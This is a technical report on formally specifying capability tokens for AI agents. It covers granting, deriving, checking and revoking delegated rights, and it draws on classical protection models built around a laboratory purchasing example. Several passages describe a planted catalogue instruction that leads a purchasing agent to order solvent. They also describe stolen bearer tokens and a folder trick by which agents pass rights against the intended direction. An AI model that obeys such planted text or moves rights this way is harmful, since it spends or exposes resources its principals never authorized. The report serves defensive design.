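# Formal specification of capability tokens for AI agents: granting, delegating, checking and revoking the right to act

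## What a capability token is and why agents need a precise definition of one

A capability token is a piece of data that gives its holder the right to perform stated actions, in a form that nobody else can forge. For example, a token might let a program place orders with two named suppliers, for at most 200 dollars an order, until three in the afternoon. The party that grants the right usually signs the data cryptographically, and the service that receives a request checks the signature and the limits before it acts. The idea comes from operating-system research of the 1960s. It has returned because AI agents now delegate work to each other, and an agent that delegates part of a job must also delegate some rights. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software.

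### Capabilities and access-control lists

Any system that protects its resources needs a record of who may do what to each resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) presents this record as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. In its example, Alice may read the password file and write to a file called foo, Bob may read the password file and the message of the day, and Carol may do everything that either of them can. An *access-control list* is one column of the table, stored with that file, so the list for foo shows that Alice and Carol may write to it. A capability system stores the table by rows instead, so Alice holds a list of what she may do and the files have no lists.

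A *capability*, in the sense used here, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. The word dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a hypothetical operating system, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers. In that design, every running computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it or run it as a program.

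Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, even though both can be drawn from the same table of rights, one as its columns and the other as its rows. Under an access-control list, a user refers to a file by a name that anyone may type and that carries no right, whereas a capability combines the name with the right. Access-control lists also depend on a stable set of users, which in practice means accounts created by an administrator. In a capability system, a program can start another program and give it its own small set of capabilities, which suits an agent that starts five helpers in a minute far better. The table also shows rights only at one moment and omits the rules by which they change. Miller and colleagues hold that no description of a security mechanism is complete without those rules, and by that standard a specification of capability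 tokens must include them.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Under an access-control list, a program normally asks to open a file by name without indicating which of its rights it is using. The request succeeds if any right attached to the program's account allows it. Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a person walks up to a door and it either opens or stays shut.

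The standard example of the harm comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells it as a nearly true story. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues had also altered the compiler to write statistics on which language features people used to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", a standing right to write any file in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

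Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write to SYSX either, since some users may legitimately write there. A check for the name BILL would protect only one of the sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing between its own authority and that of the user who ran it, but some applications soon needed to choose among more than two authorities. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

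Tightening the access-control list does not help much. If the list lets the compiler write only STAT in SYSX, BILL is safe, but a malicious user can still give STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler runs with authority from two sources and has no way to keep them apart. Such a program is a *confused deputy*, meaning that someone without a right can get the program to use its own right on their behalf.

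With capabilities, the compiler starts with one for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability and never handles a file name. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one, so the attack cannot begin. Hardy wrote as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system, so the article's claim that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals deserves some caution, but the argument about the compiler does not depend on that claim.

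### Capabilities that travel as data

An operating system can keep capabilities in protected memory, where programs cannot tamper with them. Agents often run on machines that belong to different organisations, with no common operating system to protect their capabilities, so the capabilities have to be sent as signed or otherwise authenticated data. A capability in this form is a *capability token*.

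The change has drawbacks. Miller and colleagues liken SPKI, an older scheme of signed authorization certificates, to a set of physical keys, because a holder can give a copy to anyone. In object-capability systems, by contrast, a right can pass only between parties that already have access to one another. A holder of keys can also be careless about which one to use. If an agent's software attaches every token it holds to every request and leaves the receiving service to find one that fits, ambient authority and the confused deputy problem return.

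Many tokens in use today are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash, which a thief can spend as easily as the owner. OAuth is a framework that lets people give one application access to another, for instance to read a calendar, without sharing a password.

A *holder-bound token* works only if the presenter proves that it controls a particular key. The issuer writes the holder's public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the token. For each request, the holder signs a fresh message with the matching private key, and the service checks the signature against the key in the token. A thief who copied the token but not the private key cannot use it. OAuth already has such a mechanism, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Holder binding protects only against theft, because an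 agent that has been tricked still has its key and will sign the harmful request itself.

### Tools, planted instructions and work passed between agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through *tools*, which are functions or services such as "search the catalogue" or "place an order". An *invocation* is one call of a tool with particular argument values. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues for deciding at each invocation whether an agent may act, rather than giving it a broad credential at the start. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

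Tools also bring in outside text, some of which may be hostile. *Prompt injection* is text that somebody plants in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for them. For example, a supplier's catalogue page might contain a line telling purchasing agents to order 500 dollars' worth of solvent at once. If the agent that reads it has unrestricted access to the laboratory's purchasing account, the order may well go through. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human user. The parallel is close, but Hardy's compiler had a fixed rule for which capability went with which output, whereas in an agent the language model often makes that choice, and planted text can influence it. Capability tokens therefore cannot stop the deception, but they usefully limit how much a deceived agent can do.

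Agents also pass work to other agents, and existing protocols give limited help with this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a uniform way to connect to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, found in February that MCP gave callers full use of a tool, with no native way to restrict them to, say, reading. A July 2026 revision of MCP refined authorization in six ways, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes as covering discovery, validation and long-lived workflows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), which reviewed work up to the end of August, still concluded that MCP and A2A improve interoperability without establishing trustworthy delegation.

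Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. The same buying agent may work for two laboratories with different budgets on the same afternoon, so reliably identifying an agent and looking up what it may do is not enough.

### A laboratory with three agents

The rest of this report uses one example. A laboratory manager asks a coordinator agent to get supplies by the end of the day and signs a token, T0. Because the ordering service trusts the manager's key, the manager is the *root issuer* and T0 is the *root token*. No token derived from T0 can grant more rights than T0 does. The coordinator then derives T1 for a buying agent and T2 for a price-checking agent.

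| Token | Holder | Invocations it permits | Total spending | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Coordinator | Search the catalogue freely; place orders with supplier A, B or C, each of 0 to 500 dollars | 500 dollars | 18:00 |
| T1 | Buying agent | Place orders with supplier A or B, each of at most 200 dollars | No figure of its own | 15:00 |
| T2 | Price-checking agent | Search the catalogue | No orders | No time of its own |

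The manager, the three agents and the ordering service are *principals*, parties that can hold or grant rights. The conditions on supplier and amount are *constraints* on the arguments of an order. The *enforcement point* is the part of the ordering service that checks a token and a request, then allows or refuses the invocation.

If the price-checking agent reads the planted line about solvent, it still cannot order anything with T2. The buying agent is more exposed, but with T1 it cannot place a 500-dollar order or buy from supplier C. It could still place a 200-dollar order with supplier A that nobody wanted.

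### What a formal semantics has to settle

Two competent programmers could implement the table differently, because it doesn't specify how to count spending across tokens. Suppose the coordinator uses T0 to place an order for 400 dollars, and an hour later the buying agent uses T1 to place one for 150. Both orders are within the limit on a single order. An enforcement point that counts spending separately for each token permits the second order, bringing the laboratory's total to 550 dollars, but one that charges every order to the root token refuses it.

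A *formal semantics* removes that freedom. It is a set of definitions exact enough that any two implementers who follow them reach the same decision on every request, and that people can prove theorems about them. In mathematical terms, let *S* be the set of possible states of the system (who holds which tokens, how much they have spent, what time it is) and *R* the set of possible requests. The semantics includes a function

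decide : *S* × *R* → {permit, refuse}

which assigns exactly one answer to every pair of a state and a request, including the pairs that nobody thought about when they wrote the table. If two enforcement points both compute this function, they agree everywhere. A theorem is then a statement about all the states that the system can reach. One that the manager would care about runs: however the agents behave, the accepted orders under T0 and the tokens derived from it never add up to more than 500 dollars.

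Notation alone does not achieve this. Surapani and colleagues write an invocation as a list of parts, including the chain of principals, the operation, its target and the delegated scope, but they say this is a shared vocabulary and "not formal semantics". The list names the parts of a request but does not give a rule for which combinations to permit.

For capability tokens the definitions have to answer at least five questions, and the laboratory raises all of them within an afternoon.

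- **Who holds what?** The buying agent sends a copy of T1 to the price-checking agent. If T1 is a bearer token, the price-checking agent can now buy. If T1 is holder-bound, it has a useless string of data.
- **What does a token permit?** An order for 190 dollars attracts a 15-dollar delivery charge. T1 either covers it or does not, depending on what "amount" means.
- **Who may derive a token?** The buying agent wants help and tries to derive a further token from T1 for a helper. Nothing in the table forbids this, and nothing allows it.
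- **When does a token stop working?** The buying agent sends an order at 14:59 and the ordering service receives it at 15:01. Or the manager withdraws T0 at noon, and somebody has to know whether T1 went with it.
- **What counts as use?** Supplier A rejects an order for 200 dollars because the item is out of stock. Either 500 dollars remain in the budget or 300 do.

None of these questions has a single correct answer. A specification may treat the delivery charge either way, as long as it states which and every enforcement point follows that rule.

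### Competing definitions, and no standard yet

Proposals for capability tokens are appearing faster than exact definitions of them. A thoughtful paper from Google DeepMind, for example, still leaves a basic point open. Tomašev and colleagues object to giving sub-agents raw access keys and suggest "Delegation Capability Tokens" instead, built on the existing token formats macaroons or Biscuits. Their example is a token for a Google Drive server that grants read-only access to one project's folder. Each agent in a chain could add restrictions before passing the token on. The proposal takes up one paragraph, and the paper describes its protocol suggestions as illustrative, not definitive.

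Under that paragraph, a token also becomes invalid if a delegatee attempts to exceed its scope. This rule can be read in two ways when the laboratory's buying agent requests an order of 250 dollars under T1. On the first reading, the enforcement point refuses that order but T1 stays valid, so a later order for 150 dollars succeeds. On the second, the attempt invalidates T1, and the later order fails too. The second reading has some appeal, since an agent that exceeds its scope may have come under someone else's control. But it would also let an attacker disable the buying agent for the day by planting one sentence that provokes an excessive request, and every enforcement point that accepts T1 would have to be notified that it is invalid. An outline can leave the choice between these readings open, but a specification has to make it.

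Other papers go into more detail, and their designs differ. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, with a delegation token that the user signs. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) uses an ordered chain of "Delegation Grants" that leads back to a trusted root. *SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a delegation token with nine parts, including the permitted actions, a cryptographic fingerprint of the parent token, and the purpose of the task as a vector of numbers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses a credential that a human owner issues to one particular agent, which expires at a set time and can be revoked earlier.

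The definitions differ in more than format. T1, which the coordinator derives and grants to the buying agent, fits the definition in *SentinelAgent* because an agent can be the source of a token. It does not fit the definition in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* as it stands, because the issuer there is the human owner. The purpose vector in *SentinelAgent* also makes it harder to get identical decisions everywhere. Two enforcement points that compare purposes numerically will agree only if they produce their vectors with the same model and use the same distance threshold.

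Standards bodies have not yet chosen among the candidates. The main venue is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose OAuth group is examining how its framework should change for agents. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) surveyed the field in December 2026 and found two unrelated proposals both called AAuth. One is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. A separate IETF group is working on a scheme for AI identity management, and the OAuth community has produced many more drafts.

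Most of these documents carry less weight than they appear to. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF attaches a notice to individual drafts saying that it does not endorse them and that they have no formal standing in its standards process. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), by Carleton, Steele, Parecki and colleagues, carries this notice even though staff of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write it. That draft covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves access on behalf of a user out of scope, so it would not define T0 in any case. A draft gains weight when a working group adopts it, but it is still only a candidate. On 3 December 2026, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the OAuth group whether to adopt Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP*, which would let a server announce that it always issues holder-bound tokens.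 This would help a client tell what kind of token to expect, but it would not answer any of the laboratory's other questions.

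## Writing down the state of the system and the moves that can change it

The laboratory's open questions are easier to settle together than one at a time. A specification can do this by defining a *state*, which is everything that can change over time and affect a decision, and the *moves* that can change the state. Each move has an effect and a precondition that must hold before the move can happen.

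### The state at noon

For capability tokens the state needs at least the parts below.

| Part of the state | In the laboratory at 12:00 |
|---|---|
| Principals | The manager, the three agents, the ordering service |
| Resources | The catalogue and the purchasing account |
| Tokens signed so far | T0, T1, T2 |
| Parent of each derived token | T0 for both T1 and T2 |
| Copies | The coordinator has all three; the buying agent has T1; the price-checking agent has T2 |
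| Clock | 12:00 |
| Revocation record | Empty |
| Log of accepted orders | 150 dollars, supplier A, under T1 |

A separate list of *live* tokens, those that still work, would be redundant and could contradict the rest. Anyone can compute it. Let chain(*t*) be the token *t* with its parent, its parent's parent and so on up to the root. Then

live(*t*) ⇔ for every *u* in chain(*t*): *u* ∉ revoked and now < expiry(*u*)

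where a token with no time of its own counts as having an infinite one. T2 has no expiry time, but this definition still ends it at 18:00, because T0 ends then.

### Six moves

In the next table, *t′* ⊑ *t* means that *t* permits every invocation that *t′* permits. The table assumes holder-bound tokens. Each move changes only the parts of the state listed under its effects.

| Move | Precondition | Effect |
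|---|---|---|
| issue | The issuer controls a root key that the enforcement point trusts; *t* is new | *t* exists, with no parent; its holder has a copy |
| derive | The deriving principal has *t* and controls the key named in it; *t* is live and lets its holder derive; *t′* is new and *t′* ⊑ *t* | *t′* exists, with parent *t*; the deriving principal has a copy |
| send | The sender has a copy of *t* and can reach the receiver | The receiver has a copy |
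| invoke | The caller has *t* and controls the key named in it; *t* is live and permits the invocation; the cost fits what remains under the root token | The log gains the invocation, charged to the root token |
| revoke | The revoking principal signed *t* or one of its ancestors | The revocation record gains *t* |
| expire | The new time is later than the old | The clock shows the new time |

At 09:00 the manager issues T0 to the coordinator, which derives T1 and T2 and sends them on. At 11:00 the buying agent orders goods for 150 dollars from supplier A. T1 is live and permits the order, and 500 dollars remain under T0, so the order is added to the log. At 12:20 the agent tries to place an order for 250 dollars. T1 does not permit it, so the move cannot happen and the state does not change. Under one reading of the Google DeepMind proposal, the failed attempt would also invalidate T1. A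 designer who wants this must add an effect for failed invocations. At 15:00 T1 expires without anyone revoking it. If the manager revokes T0 at 16:00, T2 stops working too, because the definition of "live" covers the whole chain.

Whether the buying agent may derive a token for a helper now depends on T1's terms for derivation. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an Internet-Draft, restricts derivation with a depth limit. A holder can derive a token without contacting the root issuer, but only with equal or narrower rights and within the parent's limits on depth and lifetime. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft, sets the same three conditions, so there is some agreement on what the precondition of derive should contain.

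The table can also be used to prove that a claim always holds, by checking that it is true at the start and that every move keeps it true. Such a claim is called an *invariant*. One example is the manager's claim that accepted orders under T0 never total more than 500 dollars. The total starts at zero, five of the six moves don't change the log, and invoke adds an order only if it fits within the amount remaining. No sequence of moves can therefore break the limit, however long it is and whatever the agents have read.

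### The access matrix and the safety question

Other claims are harder to prove, such as the claim that the price-checking agent will never be able to place an order. These claims are about which agents can end up with which rights, and researchers built the classical models of protection largely to settle them.

Butler Lampson introduced the *access matrix*, a table of who may do what to each resource, in 1971. In the classical models, its rows are subjects (active parties, such as running programs) and its columns are objects. The matrix records too little to serve as the state for capability tokens. It has no clock, and it cannot show that T1 came from T0. If its rights come from a finite list, as they usually do, then "orders of at most 200 dollars from A or B" becomes 400 separate rights, even if orders must be in whole dollars. Lampson also suggested rules for changing the cells, but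 Miller and colleagues observe that later generations learned the table without those rules.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, supplied such rules in a general form. Their state is a triple (*S*, *O*, *P*) of subjects, objects and matrix. The designer of a system writes a finite set of *commands*. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations. There are six of these: enter a right into a cell, delete one, create a subject or an object, and destroy a subject or an object. For the laboratory, one command might be:

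```
command allow_order(boss, agent, account)
  if own in (boss, account)
  then enter order into (agent, account)
end
```

Commands have no loops and cannot test for the absence of a right. In the paper's example, Sam creates the files Code and Data, then lets Joe execute Code and read Data. This takes four commands and adds two columns to the matrix.

The *safety question* is whether a right can leak. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands ends with one that enters *r* into a cell that did not contain it. Nearly every useful system is unsafe in this sense, because owners give rights away on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. In the laboratory, that means removing the manager and the coordinator, then checking whether the right to order could still spread among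 the remaining agents.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every such system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order, and holds a right over itself named after the symbol in its cell. The subject under the reading head also has a right named after the machine's current internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Suppose that under one rule, when the machine reads X in state *q*, it writes Y, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights *q* and X, replaces X with Y, deletes *q* and gives *p* to the neighbour on the left. When the head runs off the used part of the tape, another command creates a new subject. The right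 named after the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for all machines.

Safety may still be decidable for particular systems, although people often take the result to mean that it never is. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that the theorem shows it is possible, "indeed, depressingly easy", to design rules with an undecidable safety question. Harrison and colleagues prove that safety is decidable if every command performs only one operation, though they concede that such systems are not very realistic. It is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the problem is then complete for polynomial space, which probably means exponential running time. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the general case remains undecidable even if deletion is banned, so leaving revocation out of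 a specification doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to analyze.

The 1976 paper also contains two errors, which Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects. One is in the proof of how hard the one-operation case is. The other is in the step from asking whether a right can leak anywhere to asking whether it can leak to a particular object. The corrected proof shows that the second question, which is closer to what a laboratory manager would ask, is also undecidable.

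### Take and grant

Two months after that paper appeared, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented a model with a very different answer, and Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, developed it further. The *take-grant model* draws the state as a graph, in which an arrow from *x* to *y* carries the rights that *x* has over *y*. Two of the possible rights are special, *take* and *grant*. The designer does not get to write commands. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the only four rules, each of which a subject *x* can apply:

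- Take: if *x* has the take right over *y*, and *y* has a right over *z*, then *x* acquires that right over *z*.
- Grant: if *x* has the grant right over *y*, and *x* has a right over *z*, then *y* acquires that right over *z*.
- Create: *x* makes a new subject or object and has any rights it likes over it.
- Remove: *x* drops some of its own rights over *y*.

Snyder works through a small graph in which rights seem able to flow in one direction only. Recast for the laboratory, it looks like this:

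price-checking agent —grant→ buying agent —order→ purchasing account

The price-checking agent can give rights to the buying agent but has no take right with which to get any back. Four moves get round the obstacle:

1. The price-checking agent creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the buying agent the grant right over the folder.
3. The buying agent grants the folder the right to order on the account.
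4. The price-checking agent takes that right from the folder.

A one-way channel between two agents that can share a folder therefore doesn't stop rights from passing the other way. The direction of take and grant arrows between subjects doesn't affect where a right can end up. If every vertex is a subject, *p* can acquire a right over *q* exactly when some *s* already has that right and a path of take and grant arrows, followed in either direction, joins *p* to *s*. The conditions are longer when the graph also contains passive objects, because a path through objects works only with certain patterns of arrows, but they still depend only on the starting graph.

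This makes the question easy to answer. A program can check the conditions by searching the graph, in time proportional to the number of vertices and arrows, without trying out sequences of moves. This works even though the subjects may create any number of new vertices.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates in passing the right along, which is sensible for agents because planted text may have tricked them into helping an attacker. Snyder also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must make a move. In the folder example it is two, so an attacker would have to deceive both agents. If the price-checking agent had the take right over the buying agent, the attacker would have to deceive only one.

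Both models have similar states and allow unlimited creation, but they differ in their moves. A designer who accepts a short fixed list of moves, such as the six for tokens, gets an algorithm for deciding safety. Since derive requires *t′* ⊑ *t*, nobody can obtain a right under T0 that T0 itself lacks, and who can obtain which of T0's rights depends on who can reach whom. If a later version of the specification lets anyone add rules such as "a holder of both X and Y may create Z", it moves back towards the commands of the 1976 model, and safety may no longer be decidable.

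### Four ways to acquire a reference

In the take-grant model, a subject with the take right can remove nothing from its neighbour but can copy any of its rights without asking. Object-capability systems have no such move. One program gets a right from another only if the other sends it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists every way in which a program called Bob can come to hold a reference to a program called Carol:

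- Initial conditions: Bob already has the reference when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: Bob creates Carol and at that moment has the only reference to Carol.
- Endowment: Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in. A coordinator that starts a helper with access to the catalogue is doing this.
- Introduction: Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

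Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of programs with no path between them stay separate forever, because no program can introduce them. Ensuring that no path connects an untrusted agent to a right is therefore enough to keep the agent from getting it.

Course slides from Stanford University present capabilities as rows of the access matrix, which leaves most of this out. Miller and colleagues list three properties that the rows do not specify and that object-capability systems have: naming a resource also conveys the right to it, Alice needs a connection to Bob before she can pass him a right, and a program must choose which right it is using. Without the third property, an agent with a tidy list of its own rights could still be a confused deputy. In the table of moves, the choice of right appears in invoke, which names a particular token, and the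 need for a connection appears in send.

Jerry Leichter, writing on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, admired the paper but complained that it "cheats a bit" by answering objections to capabilities with extensions to the capability model. His complaint has some merit. The particular set of rules confines a right, and a specification does not adopt those rules just by calling its tokens capabilities.

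### Permission and authority

The rules so far concern what an agent may do directly, which Miller calls *permission*. *Authority* covers every effect that an agent can bring about, directly or through others. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the password file but Bob may not. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to write there, Bob has authority to change the file, even though he lacks permission.

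The laboratory has the same arrangement, so withholding an order token from the price-checking agent protects the laboratory less than it appears to. T2 permits no orders, but the buying agent reads the price-checking agent's reports. If it buys whatever they recommend, the price-checking agent has the authority to spend up to 200 dollars at a time with suppliers A and B. Whoever planted the line about solvent in the catalogue has the same authority if that line appears in a report.

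Authority depends on what every program along the way will do, so it cannot be calculated exactly, and Miller works with upper bounds. Checking only current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because it misses indirect authority. The *topology-only* bound assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can. It is safe and easy to compute, but it makes many harmless arrangements look unsafe. For instance, if the price-checking agent can send messages to the coordinator, the bound on the price-checking agent's authority is everything T0 permits, including a 500-dollar order from supplier C. A *partially behavioural* bound also accounts for how some of the programs are known to behave, and can be much tighter.

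Suppose the laboratory puts a short conventional program between the price-checking agent and the other two, and this program passes on only a product number and a price. The price-checking agent can still report a false price, but it can no longer relay an instruction to buy solvent. Nobody can prove much about how a language model will respond to a message, so in practice only conventional programs like this filter can tighten the bound. Miller defined both notions informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both and of their bounds, which a specification could build on.

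### When a capability is a string of bits

Object-capability rules rely on a platform that keeps references separate from ordinary data, so no program can write a reference down and show it to another. A token is ordinary data, so it lacks this protection. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", meaning that anyone who can learn or work out a number has it.

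Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that secrets can leak when a capability can be copied as data. Suppose a program with low security clearance can write to a low memory segment, and a program with high clearance may only read from it. The low program copies its write capability into the segment. The high program reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets into the segment. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack fails on most capability systems, which move data and capabilities through separate operations, but they accept that it succeeds where the system cannot tell the two apart. Systems that send tokens between machines cannot tell them apart. Miller also argues that any channel that can carry bits between machines that do not trust each other can carry permissions too.

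Suppose T1 is a bearer token, and the buying agent's software writes every request, including the token, to a log that the price-checking agent can read. The price-checking agent can now place orders, even though no one deliberately gave it that right. The principle that "only connectivity begets connectivity" fails here if the model counts only channels intended for passing rights as connections.

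The repair is to put knowledge into the state. Pluribus, the protocol that Miller describes for linking programs on different machines, represents each object by an unguessable random number. Someone who does not know the number can learn it only from someone who does and who can communicate with them. That restores the principle, but as a statement about secrets, and every channel that carries bits now counts as a connection. In the specification, the list of copies becomes a function knows(*p*), the set of strings that principal *p* knows or can compute. The send move then covers any such string and any receiver who can read what *p* writes, including in logs and shared documents. The precondition of invoke depends on the kind of token:

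- bearer token: *t* ∈ knows(*p*)
- holder-bound token: *t* ∈ knows(*p*) and key(*t*) ∈ knows(*p*)

where key(*t*) is the private key that matches the public key in *t*. With a holder-bound T1 the leaked log does no harm, as long as the private key never appears in it.

Holder binding does not stop deliberate sharing. Miller points out that if one machine gives another all its private keys, the second can impersonate the first in every way. The buying agent could also keep its key and sign requests for others. A specification can therefore include the claim that T1 works only with the help of somebody who knows the buying agent's key, but not the claim that only the buying agent benefits from T1.

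The alternative is to run the agents on one platform that keeps the tokens in protected storage and gives each agent only index numbers for its own tokens. An agent can then repeat its index numbers to anyone without giving away a right, and the object-capability rules hold again within the platform. The laboratory could do this for its own three agents but could hardly do it for its suppliers' agents. Everyone who relies on those rules must also trust the platform.

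### Listing the trusted components

A specification should say which parts of the system have to work correctly for its guarantees to hold. A practical way to find them is to go through the preconditions and ask, for each, what the check relies on. In Niyikiza's design, an enforcement point can verify a whole chain offline with only the root issuer's public key, which keeps the list short, but the draft still has to deal with stolen root keys, stolen holder keys and clocks that disagree. For the laboratory the list looks like this:

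| Component | Moves that rely on it | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's private key | issue | A thief issues new root tokens with any limits |
| Coordinator's private key | derive, invoke | A thief with a copy of T0 spends what remains of the 500 dollars, with any of the three suppliers, until 18:00 |
| Buying agent's private key | invoke | A thief with a copy of T1 places orders of up to 200 dollars with A or B until 15:00 |
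| Enforcement point and the machine it runs on | invoke | Any order goes through |
| Clock of the ordering service | derive, invoke, expire | If it runs ten minutes slow, T1 works until 15:10 |
| Revocation record and log | revoke, invoke | Revoked tokens still work, or orders exceed 500 dollars |

"The machine it runs on" includes an operating system, and few operating systems have correctness proofs like those for the seL4 kernel.

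Each guarantee needs its own list. The claim that orders under T0 stay within 500 dollars holds even if an attacker controls all three agents, so its list excludes the agents' keys and language models. T0 does permit orders from supplier C, so the claim that nobody places one depends on how the coordinator behaves, and its list must include the coordinator's language model.

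## Defining what a token permits and when one token is narrower than another

The derive move requires *t′* ⊑ *t*, and the invoke move requires that *t* permits the invocation. An enforcement point cannot check either condition until the specification defines what a token permits.

### A token as a set of invocations

Niyikiza defines C(*T*) as the set of all pairs of a tool and its arguments that the token *T* authorizes. One such pair is place_order with supplier A, amount 150 and product "gloves". The relation ⊑ then becomes inclusion of sets:

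*T′* ⊑ *T* ⇔ C(*T′*) ⊆ C(*T*)

Inclusion is transitive, so checking that each token in a chain permits no more than its parent is enough to ensure that the last token permits no more than the root. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction on the length of the chain. Some tokens are incomparable. For example, a token for suppliers A and D is neither narrower nor wider than T0, because each permits orders that the other does not. A token that permits nothing is narrower than every token.

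Because the set describes one invocation at a time, it cannot express the 500-dollar limit on total spending. It also leaves out time, so Niyikiza compares expiry times under a separate rule.

Before comparing two sets, a specification also has to fix which invocations exist at all. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, do this with a schema that lists the kinds of principals, actions and resources, and they compare policies only over the requests that the schema allows. The laboratory's own table shows why this matters. It gives T0 orders "of 0 to 500 dollars" and T1 orders "of at most 200 dollars". Read literally, T1 permits an order for −50 dollars and T0 does not, so T1 is not narrower than T0. The difference could cost money, since a negative order would increase what remains of the budget. Either the schema must exclude negative amounts or T1 needs a lower limit. The versions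 below have one:

```
T0   search_catalogue   no constraints
     place_order        supplier: A, B or C
                        amount:   0 to 500
                        product:  anything

T1   place_order        supplier: A or B
                        amount:   0 to 200
                        product:  anything
```

### Comparing texts instead of sets

A checker cannot decide inclusion by listing the two sets. If amounts are in whole cents, T1 permits 40,002 combinations of supplier and amount for each product. A catalogue search can contain any text, so C(T0) is infinite. The checker therefore needs a procedure that reads the texts of the two tokens and answers "accept" or "reject". Two properties describe how well the answers match the sets:

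- The procedure is *sound* if it never accepts a wider child: whenever it accepts, C(child) ⊆ C(parent).
- It is *complete* if it accepts every narrower child: whenever C(child) ⊆ C(parent), it accepts.

Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. An unsound checker lets an agent amplify its rights, while an incomplete one refuses some harmless delegations.

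Niyikiza requires a procedure to be sound but allows it to be incomplete. It must also finish on every input and be deterministic, meaning that independent implementations always give the same answer. Any two sound and complete procedures agree, because the sets being compared determine the answer. Incomplete procedures agree only if they reject the same harmless children, so the specification has to state exactly which ones. No implementer may make a checker more complete without changing the specification, because it would then accept chains that other enforcement points reject.

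### Nine types of constraint

Niyikiza's draft, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens*, has the most detailed comparison rules among the current proposals. Version 01, published on 15 June 2026, was still the latest in October and expires on 17 December. Automated checks of its rules are in progress.

The draft has nine types of constraint. The last column of the table applies when parent and child use the same type.

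| Type | Argument values it permits | The checker accepts a child if |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One given value | The value is the same |
| `range` | Numbers between two limits, either of which may be missing | Its limits are at least as tight, and it has every limit that the parent has |
| `one_of` | Values on a list | Its list is a subset of the parent's |
| `not_one_of` | Values not on a list | Its list includes everything on the parent's |
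| `contains` | Arrays that include every listed element | Its list includes everything on the parent's |
| `subset` | Arrays made up only of listed elements | Its list is a subset of the parent's |
| `wildcard` | Any value | Always |
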